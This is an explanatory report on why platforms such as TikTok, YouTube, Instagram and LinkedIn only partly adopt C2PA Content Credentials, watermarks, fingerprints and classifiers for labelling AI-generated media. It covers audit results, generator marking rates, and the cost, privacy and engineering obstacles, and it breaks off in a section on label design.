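# Why platforms fail to adopt available content provenance and detection tools

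## What are the tools, and what does it mean for a platform to adopt them?

Content provenance tools record where an image, video or sound file came from and how people have edited it since. Detection tools estimate whether AI made it. Interest in both grew as generative AI made it easy to produce realistic footage of things that never happened. Most people see such footage on platforms, which are services that distribute what their users post, such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn, Pinterest and X. People make the footage with generators, which are products that create or alter content with AI. Some companies, including Google and Meta, run both platforms and generators.

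Platforms have only partly kept their promises to use these tools. Explaining why requires some knowledge of how the tools work and a clear sense of what "adopt" means, since the word can cover anything from joining a standards body to labelling every AI-made post.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), names three core technologies for establishing where media came from: signed provenance data, watermarks and fingerprints. It treats classifiers, models that predict from the content alone whether AI made it, as a complement. The four tools give different kinds of evidence, and a platform can use any of them without the others.

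### Content Credentials

Signed provenance data mostly takes the form of Content Credentials, which are packets of information embedded in a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the format as an open standard for images, video, audio and documents. Each credential contains a signed record called a manifest, which has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which product created it or that someone cropped it. A claim ties the assertions together, and a digital signature covers the claim. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard assertions and requires two of them, a list of actions and a link to the file itself, in every manifest. For newly created content, C2PA also requires a field for the type of source, where a generator records that an AI model made the content.

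A hash links the manifest to the file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different string. To sign an image, the generator computes this hash (skipping the bytes where the manifest will sit), puts it into the manifest with the other assertions, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that it came from that private key.

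A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the manifest also carries a certificate. A certification authority, a company that checks identities, issues the certificate to confirm whose key it is. Browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a banking site belongs to the bank.

A program that reads credentials, called a validator, then works through these steps:

1. It computes the hash of the file it has received and compares it with the hash in the manifest.
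2. It checks the signature with the public key.
3. It follows the certificate back to the authority that issued it, and looks for that authority on the C2PA Trust List.
4. It checks the dates. A time stamp from a separate authority can show that the signing happened while the certificate was still in force, so a credential can outlive its certificate.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three validation results. "Valid" means nobody has altered the file or the credential, though the signer may be unknown to C2PA. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's list of known signers. In the third case, the validator finds no credential, either because no tool added one or because something removed it.

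Any change to the file, whether a harmless crop or a forgery, breaks the match at step 1. Under the standard, an editing program that supports credentials handles this by writing a new manifest for the edited file and listing the earlier version as an "ingredient", so that a reader can trace the file's history. A program without this support leaves the file with a broken credential or none.

A valid credential shows who signed a file and what the signer stated about it. Young and colleagues stress that validated provenance data does not prove that content is true, so the viewer still has to decide whether to believe the signer. For example, someone can stage a scene, film it with a camera that signs its pictures, and obtain a valid, trusted credential.

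The meaning of a missing credential is less settled. The US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners argue in *Content Credentials* (2025) that missing provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, since people withhold it for privacy or lack the equipment to add it. In its July 2026 guidance, C2PA tells readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". The agencies' position is more convincing for content on social media. C2PA itself acknowledges that platforms without support for credentials routinely remove or corrupt them, and as long as they do, a missing credential is very weak evidence of anything.

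Older metadata formats, such as Exif for photographs and IPTC for images generally, can carry some of the same information. But they have no signature, so anyone with the right program can change that information without leaving a trace.

### Where the standard came from

A credential is about as reliable as the list of signers behind it, and C2PA took more than four years to formalize that list. The coalition grew out of two earlier projects. According to Dublin Core, a metadata standards body, Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019 to promote provenance data. Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which focused on news. On 22 February 2021, Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC joined with the chip companies Arm and Intel and the photo-verification company Truepic to form C2PA and merge the technical work. In its founding announcement,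 C2PA (2021) promised platforms a method to "preserve and read" provenance data, so the founders expected platforms to do both from the outset. Of the six founders, only Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had a large social platform.

Twitter joined C2PA in May 2021. The group released a draft specification that September and the first full version in January 2022. The biggest AI companies and platform owners joined the steering committee only in 2024: Google in February, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. By January 2025, Twitter, which had been renamed X, was no longer on the committee, according to the NSA's list of members.

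Until C2PA launched its conformance programme, a company could declare that its product followed the standard without any formal test. C2PA added an official trust list to version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024 but kept using an unofficial interim list. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) gave the programme's launch date as 4 June 2025. C2PA now assesses generators, validators and certification authorities against published rules on correctness and security, and puts those that pass on a public list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares this to the testing behind the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi marks.

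The programme requires conforming generators to sign with a certificate that leads back to the trust list, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains, and conforming validators to check against that list. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Companies outside the programme can still write credentials, but a validator that relies only on the official list will report new ones as valid at most, not as trusted.

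### Watermarks, fingerprints and classifiers

A credential sits beside the content in the file, and that is why it is easy to lose. A watermark sits in the content. An encoder alters the pixels or sound samples slightly, in a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a matching decoder recovers the pattern later, often even after someone has compressed the file or taken a screenshot. (A visible watermark, such as a logo in the corner, is a different thing, and anyone can crop it out.)

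This toughness limits how much data a watermark can hold. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reviews image methods that carry between 32 and 1,024 bits, and 1,024 bits is enough for 128 letters of plain text. A watermark therefore usually holds an identifier, and the content's history is kept in a record elsewhere. A verifier who knows which identifier to expect counts how many bits match. The paper sets the required number so that unmarked content would pass by chance at most once in a million tries. For a 32-bit identifier, that means at least 30 bits must match.

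A platform can look only for watermarks whose decoders it has. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only the company that made them can read, from restricted ones, which the company licenses to chosen partners, and public ones. Finding a watermark shows that a particular system marked the content, but finding none shows little, because the video may come from a generator that uses a different watermark or none at all.

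A fingerprint is a compact code computed from a picture or sound without changing it. Unlike the hash in a manifest, it should stay nearly the same when the content changes slightly. Meta's PDQ, for instance, shrinks an image to 64 by 64 brightness values and derives 256 bits from the coarse pattern of light and dark. A recompressed copy gives almost the same bits, so a service can match it by searching a database for codes that differ in only a few places. Companies already share such codes to find known illegal images.

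A fingerprint search finds only what somebody has registered, so it can't help with a video nobody has seen before. False matches also become more likely as the database grows, because each lookup compares the file with every entry. At an error rate of one in ten million per comparison, a database of a million items would return a false match in roughly one lookup out of ten. C2PA recommends that a person review any matches.

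Watermarks and fingerprints can both help recover a lost credential. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Someone with a stripped copy of the file reads its watermark, or computes its fingerprint, and queries the repository for the manifest. C2PA calls a credential with this kind of backup "durable". It has standardised the query but runs no central repository. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints on C2PA's list of recognised methods as of 16 September 2026. The recovered manifest describes the original file, so its hash will not match the altered copy, and the link between manifest and copy is only as reliable as the watermark or fingerprint.

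Of the four tools, only classifiers can be used on content that nobody signed, marked or registered. Developers train a classifier on examples of AI-made and other content so that it can give a new file a score estimating which kind it is. The platform chooses the score above which it treats a file as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI content but also wrongly flags more of the rest. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as prone to false alarms and easy to evade. A classifier also gives the viewer no signer, date or earlier version of the file to check.

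### One video from generator to viewer

When someone asks a generator for a video of a flooded street, the generator renders the frames and, if its maker has built in both tools, adds the watermark and then writes and signs the manifest. The watermark comes first because it alters the picture, and if the picture changed after signing, the hash would no longer match. The French AI company Mistral announced that it was using both kinds of marking on 2 December 2026, in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. The marking is on by default in Mistral's own product Vibe, but customers who build on its models through the API or its Studio have to switch it on, so a video can leave a generator unmarked even when the maker has the tools ready.

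The user downloads the file with the credential inside. A screen recording, or a copy passed through a program that drops metadata, keeps at most the watermark.

At upload, the platform briefly holds the same bytes that the generator signed, so a validator can run all the checks. The platform then re-encodes the video, compressing it again into several versions for different screens and connection speeds. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls these versions "renditions". They look the same to a viewer, but their bytes are different, so the hash in the manifest no longer matches. Platforms commonly lose the attached data altogether at this point, a loss known as metadata stripping.

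Copying the old manifest into the new versions would not help, since any validator would report a mismatch. A platform that wants the record to survive can sign a new manifest for each version, listing the upload as its parent and the re-encoding among its actions. Or it can store the original manifest and rely on a watermark or fingerprint to find it again. Building either option into the upload system takes much more work than just reading the credential before re-encoding.

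By reading the manifest, the platform learns who signed it, which tool was used and the type of source. If there is no manifest, the platform can try the watermark decoders it has, look at unsigned metadata, or run a classifier. The platform must then decide for itself whether the post needs a label, since no tool makes that decision. The word "AI" in a manifest is not enough to decide, because credentials can record minor AI edits as well as wholly generated content. The flooded street is an easy case, but the platform needs a rule for harder ones, such as a holiday photograph from which the user has removed a stranger with an AI eraser.

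If the rule calls for a label, the platform shows viewers a notice that AI made or altered the content. It may put the notice on the post itself or behind a menu, and it may add C2PA's "Cr" icon, which opens a panel with the details. A short notice leaves out most of the manifest, so Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the complete manifest or explore it with other tools. Someone who doubts a video could then find out which part AI changed.

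### Levels of adoption

A platform can stop at almost any point along this path and still announce that it supports content provenance, so this report separates adoption into five levels.

| Level | What the platform does | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Becomes a member of C2PA | Look at the membership list |
| Reading signals | Looks for credentials, watermarks or other marks in uploads | Difficult, unless a label follows |
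| Labelling | Shows an AI label when it finds a signal | Upload a marked file and look at the post |
| Preserving | Keeps the provenance data available with the post | Download the posted file and run a validator, or look for the data on the post |
| Searching | Looks for AI content that carries no mark, mainly with classifiers | Upload an AI-made file without marks and look at the post |

Platforms need not adopt these levels in order. One could preserve credentials without showing a label, or label posts based on the uploader's disclosure without reading any credentials. TikTok's announcements touch several levels. In May 2024 it joined C2PA, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers* reported that TikTok would begin using credentials to help label AI-made content. TikTok also promised to preserve credentials on files after download, according to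 MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*. In July 2026 C2PA (2026) announced TikTok's move from general member to the steering committee, which changes its standing in the coalition but does not by itself label any posts. All of these are statements of intent or membership. Take-up, the actual use of a tool in a product, has to be measured on the platform at a stated date, because companies change their systems without notice.

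California's AI Transparency Act divides the work along similar lines. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the law will require large platforms, from January 2027, to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, retain it where technically feasible, tell users when it reliably indicates AI or a camera as the source, and let users inspect it. These duties cover reading, labelling and preserving, but not searching for unmarked content, so a platform could meet them all and still show the flooded street without a label if the uploader had removed the marks first.

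## How far have platforms adopted them?

An outsider can measure adoption by posting AI-generated videos and checking whether the platform labels them. If the generator has marked the files and nobody has tried to hide the marks, this measures the platform's recall on AI content that is about as easy to recognise as any. Journalists published three tests of roughly this kind between October 2025 and March 2026. In each, most platforms missed about half of the material or more.

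### What happens to marked files

The smallest test, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), used one clip. In October 2025 the newspaper made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that its credentials named OpenAI and recorded the use of generative AI. It then posted the clip, with default settings, to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X. Only YouTube labeled it, with a notice that viewers had to open the video's description to see. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. All eight platforms removed the credentials, so viewers couldn't check where the clip came from.

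One clip can't give a labelling rate, and not every platform had promised to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use credentials to do so, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat seemed to have no connection with the standard. The finding about stripping is firmer because all eight platforms did it, and an upload system probably treats most ordinary videos the same way.

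Google replied that credentials were one part of its strategy and that adoption would take time. LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and the other companies didn't respond.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported labelling rates the same month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for images, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool.

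Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. A platform may miss another company's content because it lacks the right watermark decoder, or because the two companies record the same fact in different metadata fields. The failure is harder to excuse when the same company runs both the generator and the platform. Google, for example, can check YouTube for its own watermark, SynthID, without anyone's permission.

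Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's findings. They said on background that labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond.

A platform may read a credential without showing a label. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. TikTok may have been one of them. *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (TikTok, November 2025) lists credentials among the signals behind the company's labels. Yet a month earlier, the Post's Sora video was uploaded to TikTok with its credentials intact and received no label.

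How a file reaches a platform also affects the result. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) reported that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped the metadata, as did cropping. Some of the files that platforms miss in an audit may therefore have lost their metadata on the tester's own device. But ordinary users save and crop files all the time, so a platform that relies on metadata alone will miss their posts too.

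### What changed by March 2026

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 on the same five platforms, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform.

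The International Press Telecommunications Council, which maintains metadata standards for news, published some of the detail behind these scores in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed Meta AI images that Instagram recognised.

This pattern may explain LinkedIn's score. If the audit used the three companies' tools about equally, a platform that labelled everything from two of them and nothing from the third would score 67%. A rate like this mostly reflects which pairs of generator and platform work together, so it depends on the mix of generators tested. LinkedIn would have scored higher with more files from OpenAI.

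The two audits therefore show the direction of change better than its size. Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in October. It also found that Google had become more consistent about adding credentials to what its generators make, so some of the improvement may be due to Google rather than the platforms. Pinterest rose from 55% to 67%, but the first figure covers only images, while the second covers images and videos. The 33% from October is an average over five platforms, while the 67% from March is the figure for the best two, so comparing them would greatly exaggerate the progress.

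Meta did badly at both marking AI content and recognising it. It sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that it did not seem to add credentials to images and videos made on meta.ai. Meta AI images carry an unsigned metadata field instead, and Instagram recognised only some of them. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta's own tool, Instagram missed at least 20 of those 35, because it labelled only 15 images in total.

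### How much AI content carries a mark at all?

Platforms can read only the marks that generators add. When TikTok (2024) adopted credentials, it warned that automatic labels might increase only gradually because it needed the metadata to recognise a file.

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 popular image generators to find out how commonly they marked their images. The researchers prompted each generator for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, credentials and the two kinds of watermark that had public decoders, and read the generators' documentation and any available code.

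Nineteen of the 50 (38%) used some machine-readable mark. Twelve used metadata, only five of them in the C2PA format, and eight used a watermark. Nine of the 50 (18%) put a visible notice in the picture. These totals include partial measures, so *Missing the Mark* (2026), the published version of the study, overstates these practices by describing them as "adequate". Five of the 19 marked only some of their images, and five of the nine made the visible notice optional or let paying customers avoid it. Without these partial cases, the figures fall to 28% and 8%.

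These percentages give every product equal weight, however, whether it is ChatGPT or an obscure phone app. Eight of the ten companies that offered their own models directly to the public marked their images, so the share of all AI images with a mark was probably well above 38%. Marks were rare further down the supply chain. The researchers detected a mark in only two of ten systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share and run open models, although several of the companies behind those models marked images in their own products. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed watermarks that companies keep secret. Even so, anyone who wanted an unmarked image in 2025 had dozens of generators to choose from.

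The leading generators have since added more marks. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a September study of labelling on four platforms, lists the marks each test file carried before upload. Images from OpenAI and Runway had both C2PA data and Google's SynthID watermark. Grok, the generator offered on X, used plain metadata in the 2025 study but now wrote C2PA data. A platform that reads only C2PA data would still miss the labels from Meta AI and the Chinese generator Kling. The Meta AI image still had only the unsigned field, and the Kling files carried a label in another format, on which C2PA's public checker returned an error.

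Outside the platforms, credentials remain very rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that crawls from May to July 2026 found credentials on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website, and OpenAI had signed six of the 15. Thirteen passed validation, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its hash, probably because a web server had re-encoded the image. Most of the sites on IPTC's list are news outlets, and most of their pictures are presumably photographs that were never signed, so the figure doesn't show how platforms treat AI content. It does mean that readers of those sites would hardly ever come across a credential.

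### Labels on content that people actually post

Test files come from a few well-known generators, and testers have no reason to hide where they came from. Studies of real posts give lower labeling rates. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (March 2026) found that only 16.5% of AI-made misinformation on major platforms in Europe was visibly marked as synthetic. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that AI content was most common on TikTok, at 24% of misinformation posts, followed by YouTube at 19%. Instagram had the least, at 2.6%. The labeling rate for AI content in general is probably higher than 16.5%, because people who spread false stories have a motive to remove marks or pick a generator that doesn't add them. But labels would be most useful on these people's posts.

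In December 2025 the nonprofit AI Forensics studied 354 TikTok accounts that post AI content on an industrial scale. *Agentic AI Accounts* reports that they had made more than 43,000 posts, almost entirely with generative AI. The accounts left about half of their content undisclosed, and less than 2% carried TikTok's own label, even though accounts that post almost nothing but AI content are an easy place for a platform to start looking for it.

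The lowest figure is for advertising. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October study by Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software. The company's software flagged AI media in about one in 11 Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands. Two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed the use of AI. Resemble AI benefits from alarming numbers, and some of its flags must be wrong. Still, if its software wrongly flagged 1% of the ads made without AI, roughly nine in ten flags would be right, and disclosure would still be close to zero.

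### Why the platforms' own totals settle little

The platforms' own figures seem far more impressive. TikTok reported in November 2025 that it had helped label over 1.3 billion videos. According to C2PA, the total had passed 3 billion pieces of content by July 2026.

Recall is the share of AI-made posts that carry a label. TikTok has disclosed only how many AI-made posts it labelled, not how many there were in total. People upload more than 100 million items to TikTok a day, or about 25 billion in the 250 days between the two announcements. TikTok added about 1.7 billion labels in that time, enough for roughly 7% of the uploads. By this rough calculation, TikTok labelled about two-thirds of the AI content if AI made 10% of the uploads, but only about a sixth if AI made 40%.

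Nobody outside TikTok knows the true share. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* put "AI slop", meaning mass-produced, low-quality AI content, at 59% of the videos TikTok showed to a new account. Kapwing sells video-editing software, and what TikTok recommends to a new user can differ a lot from what people upload, so the calculation can't use this figure directly. But the figure suggests that the lower estimates of recall should be taken seriously.

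The total also mixes several kinds of label. It includes posts whose creators ticked a box, and videos made with TikTok's own AI tools, which TikTok can label without detection. It also counts any posts TikTok labelled by mistake. TikTok could publish a breakdown, because its labels already show viewers whether a creator, a TikTok tool or its detection system was responsible. To estimate recall, it could also have people check a random sample of uploads for AI content and report what share of that content already had a label.

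An official European count has a similar weakness. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms file a "statement of reasons" in a public database when they restrict content. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) reports 153 million entries under the heading "Synthetic Media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms initiated most of these cases themselves rather than in response to user complaints. They reported removing posts or showing them to fewer people more often than labelling them. But the entries don't show how much synthetic media the platforms carried, or even whether they restricted a given post because it was synthetic. Platforms may also apply many labels that never enter the database.

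### Where each platform stands

Several platforms changed their practice after Indicator's March audit. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026), a post on a marketing blog, reports that YouTube began to automatically label some realistic AI content that uploaders had not disclosed. In October, YouTube added labels for AI-made music (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*). Instagram put more of the burden on creators in December (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

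X left C2PA after Elon Musk bought the company, and it showed no label in the Post's test. On 10 November 2026 its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, presented a new labelling system at a conference in New York. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported that the labels will indicate whether and how AI helped to make a post, and why X's software flagged it. Creators can dispute a label, and X hopes to train the software on their objections. O'Herlihy said that X already relies more on automatic tagging because it is much faster. If the system works, X will have adopted AI detection without rejoining C2PA. In November the system was still a test, and the example screens from the conference can't show how many AI posts the software catches or how many genuine ones it flags.

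The table gives evidence for each platform at the five levels of adoption. "Announced" means the evidence only describes the platform's practice and doesn't test how well it works.

| Platform | Joining | Reading signals | Labelling | Preserving | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Meta on the steering committee since September 2024 | Instagram recognised some Meta AI images, March 2026 | Instagram: 15 of 105 images, March 2026. Facebook: no label on one video, October 2025 | Both removed credentials, October 2025 | No test |
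| TikTok | Member since May 2024, steering committee since July 2026 | Announced, November 2025 | About a third, March 2026 | Removed credentials, October 2025 | Detection models announced, November 2025; own label on under 2% of posts from mass AI accounts, December 2025 |
| YouTube | Google on the steering committee since February 2024 | Recognised all OpenAI content, March 2026 | About half, March 2026 | Removed credentials, October 2025 | Automatic labels for some undisclosed content announced, 2026 |
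| LinkedIn | Microsoft a founder, February 2021 | Recognised all OpenAI content, March 2026 | 67%, March 2026 | Removed credentials, October 2025 | No test |
| Pinterest | Said in April 2025 that it would use the standard for images | Recognised all OpenAI content, March 2026 | 67%, March 2026 | Removed credentials, October 2025 | No test |
| X | Joined in May 2021, later left | No test | No label on one video, October 2025; new labels on trial, November 2026 | Removed credentials, October 2025 | Automatic detection on trial, November 2026 |
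| Snapchat | No known link, October 2025 | No test | No label on one video, October 2025 | Removed credentials, October 2025 | No test |

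## What does it cost a platform to read, keep and show credentials?

Cost is the obvious first explanation for these gaps. Platforms publish little about what they spend, so most of the evidence comes from C2PA, news publishers and companies that sell signing services. The work involves several tasks, and their costs differ so much that cost could explain one gap but not another.

### Reading a credential at upload

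Reading credentials is the cheapest of the three tasks. The Content Authenticity Initiative offers open-source software for working with credentials (IPTC, 2026). A platform that only reads them doesn't need a signing certificate, because a validator only has to produce correct results, according to the Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*.

The computing costs little too. The heaviest step is hashing the file. C2PA recommends SHA-256, a hash function that one modern processor core can run at about a gigabyte a second. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, roughly TikTok's volume, averaging 20 megabytes each. Hashing them all would keep about 23 cores busy all day, fewer than a single large server has. A real system would need spare capacity for busy hours and failures, but platforms already re-encode the same videos, which takes far more computing.

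Engineers' time is the larger expense. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, reports that several engineers who had implemented C2PA described "non-trivial engineering effort" and said the system needs a long-term commitment to maintain it. One reason is that the standard keeps changing. C2PA released version 2.3 in February 2026 and was on version 2.4 by July. A validator may report a manifest as "unknown" if the manifest uses features from a version the validator doesn't support.

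### Looking in the right field

A platform must also know where in a file to look. IPTC's Digital Source Type vocabulary includes a standard term for AI-generated media. OpenAI, Google and Meta all use this vocabulary, but OpenAI and Google write it inside a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta AI writes it in the file's ordinary photo metadata, without a signature.

IPTC used the results of the March 2026 audit to infer which metadata each platform read. LinkedIn seemed to read C2PA manifests but not the unsigned field that Meta used, so it labelled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. TikTok and YouTube also missed the unsigned field. Instagram seemed to read only the unsigned field. Pinterest checked for both but picked up only OpenAI's credentials, because Google used a different version of the C2PA specification and wrote more complex manifests.

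IPTC inferred what platforms read from the labels that appeared, so it couldn't distinguish a platform that didn't read a mark from one that read it but chose not to show a label. Still, the pattern is too regular to be chance. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places, which would help platforms that read only one.

Platforms have reason to be wary of the unsigned field because anyone can edit it. Someone could add the AI term to a genuine news photograph and repost it to discredit it. Young and colleagues warn of attacks that make authentic content look synthetic in this way, and recommend that platforms show validated C2PA data by default and clearly distinguish anything less certain. A platform could follow that advice and still read the field, for example to decide when to run a classifier. Meta could also remove doubt about the field in its own images by signing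 them.

None of these mismatches required an invention. Pinterest already read Meta's field, and LinkedIn already read Google's manifests.

### Why platforms strip metadata

Platforms were removing metadata long before credentials existed, partly because ordinary software drops it. A program that resizes a photograph decodes the file into pixels, changes them and writes a new file. The new file may lack the original's metadata unless someone has configured the program to copy it. Video transcoding software works similarly.

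Platforms also remove credentials to make files smaller. A 20-kilobyte manifest adds almost nothing to the size of a video, but it would increase the size of a 40-kilobyte thumbnail by half, and a platform may send that thumbnail to millions of people. C2PA allows signers to compress manifests or replace them with a link to a copy stored elsewhere.

The third reason is privacy. Phones can record the coordinates where someone took a picture, so a person who posts a photograph of a new sofa could also reveal where they live. Removing all metadata is a simple way to prevent this.

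News publishers strip metadata too. C2PA's implementation guidance gives The New York Times as an example and links to a 2019 survey. The newspaper helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative that same year, so a missing credential is poor evidence that a company opposes provenance.

These reasons explain how the practice began better than why it continues. Cloudflare runs a content delivery network (servers around the world that store and send files for other companies' websites). Under one setting in its *Preserve Content Credentials*, customers can keep an image's copyright tag and any credentials while discarding all other metadata. A platform could do the same and still delete the location from the ordinary photo metadata.

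### The privacy objection to credentials

The manifest itself can hold sensitive information, however. The World Privacy Forum reports that C2PA products can record GPS coordinates, times and camera details, among other data. It cites an expert who tried the technology on an election observation mission and warned that metadata identifying a phone and its owner could expose people to persecution. C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that a government that issues digital certificates to citizens could use signed media to pursue journalists.

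C2PA's first response to privacy concerns is to make the system opt-in. In its guidance, it advises companies to explain what data they collect and get the creator's consent before collecting it. In January 2024, C2PA removed statements about identified people from the core specification. A separate group formed a month later to develop optional ways for creators to attach their names.

Its second solution is redaction. A program can delete a sensitive assertion, such as the location, and add a new manifest recording the deletion. The rest of the history can still be checked. However, a program cannot redact the list of editing actions, and the new manifest normally reveals what kind of information is missing.

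Both answers depend on companies that C2PA does not control. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA can't force companies to follow its privacy guidance, and IPTC wrote in July 2026 that many tools still handled redaction poorly. IPTC therefore advises news publishers to remove every existing manifest before publication and sign a new one containing only what they will vouch for. This protects sources, but readers lose the signed history that starts at the camera.

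The privacy objection is strong for a protester's photograph but much weaker for most AI-generated images. To label an AI image, a platform needs to know that a model made it, and perhaps which one, but not anyone's name or location. Some AI manifests may include the user's prompt or a source photograph, which can be private, but a platform could leave those out and sign a new manifest that keeps only the AI disclosure. Privacy is therefore a good reason to edit credentials before showing them to the public, but little reason to ignore the AI disclosure at upload.

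### Keeping the credential through re-encoding

A platform that wants to pass credentials on has to sign its own changes, which adds work. C2PA says creating a manifest is "not a lightweight operation", because the software must produce a signature and may have to contact other services. It recommends doing so as rarely as possible. But if a platform makes six versions of a video, each one needs a valid manifest for viewers to be able to check the version they receive.

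Cloudflare has shown that a delivery network can keep credentials when it resizes images. Allen writes in *Preserving content provenance by integrating Content Credentials into Cloudflare Images* that delivery networks frequently stripped them during resizing. On 3 February 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced a setting that keeps them. Allen gives the example of a Nikon photograph that a news site shrinks from 8,256 by 5,504 pixels to 800 by 533. Cloudflare leaves the camera's manifest unchanged and adds a second one that records the resize and carries Cloudflare's own signature. To do this, Cloudflare had to obtain a certificate and join the trust list.

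A news site can switch this on in a dashboard. The largest platforms run their own delivery systems, so they would have to build an equivalent. Video is harder than still images. Apps download a video in short fragments, so the signer needs to hash each fragment separately for the app to check one without downloading the whole file. The hashing method for common video formats also doesn't work with compressed manifests. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast as a single video file, according to IPTC, but in July 2026 nobody was using credentials for live streaming outside trials.

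The certificates would be a trivial expense for a large platform. According to IPTC, a publisher's identity certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars or euros a year. SSL.com, a company that issues certificates, gives makers of approved products a free one for signing manifests. Its chief executive argues that the cost of meeting C2PA's rules could otherwise shut out small developers (Grove, in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*). The offer includes up to 10,000 time stamps, which a platform receiving 100 million uploads a day would use up in about nine seconds if it stamped them all. A large platform would therefore have to buy or run its own time-stamping service.

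Getting approved takes more work. In *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, Shanley (2026) lists a technical and security evaluation, legal paperwork, protection of the private keys and continual updates as the specification changes. Shanley writes for DigiCert, which sells a service that handles these tasks and so has an interest in making them sound demanding. Trust over IP reported in May 2025 that companies would at first only have to declare that they met the requirements, because audits would have delayed the launch.

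There is also a queue for C2PA approval. By 14 May 2026, C2PA had approved 54 products from 31 companies, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. A wait might delay a platform's plans to sign files, but it wouldn't stop the platform from reading them. IPTC, a standards body with far fewer resources than Meta, has passed the approval programme and signs the pictures on its own blog.

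### Storing manifests

Storage looks affordable if the platform keeps only the manifests it receives. Even at 100 kilobytes each, manifests for 100 million daily uploads would add 10 terabytes a day, compared with 2,000 terabytes for the uploads themselves at 20 megabytes each.

LinkedIn's approach suggests a way to make this information visible with less work. LinkedIn displays the "Cr" icon on images with valid credentials, and the panel behind the icon names the tool and the owner of the signing certificate. IPTC found that the displayed image no longer contains the manifest, which spares LinkedIn the work of signing each version. But viewers have to trust LinkedIn's summary, and anyone who downloads the image gets no credential with it.

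Recovering lost credentials is more expensive, and the method is less settled. IPTC says that watermark repositories can be costly to maintain, and that the specification currently requires validators to query every registered watermarking system. With 44 watermarks registered, one unmarked picture could trigger dozens of queries. One proposed fix is to add a simple open watermark that identifies which system the validator should query, but C2PA has not yet added this to the specification.

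A fingerprint for a single image takes up very little storage, but Young and colleagues note that a video may need fingerprints for every frame and for the soundtrack, and that human reviewers need thumbnails to confirm a match. They also say that researchers have not yet worked out how best to run manifest stores, including whether to centralise them. A platform can therefore reasonably cite unfinished standards as a reason to hesitate over building a recovery system.

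### Showing the label and handling complaints

Someone also has to decide what users see. LinkedIn's engineers had to choose which technical details would help people and consider how small changes in wording affected what readers understood, according to *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*. The paper is one of the case studies that the nonprofit Partnership on AI collects from companies and other organisations.

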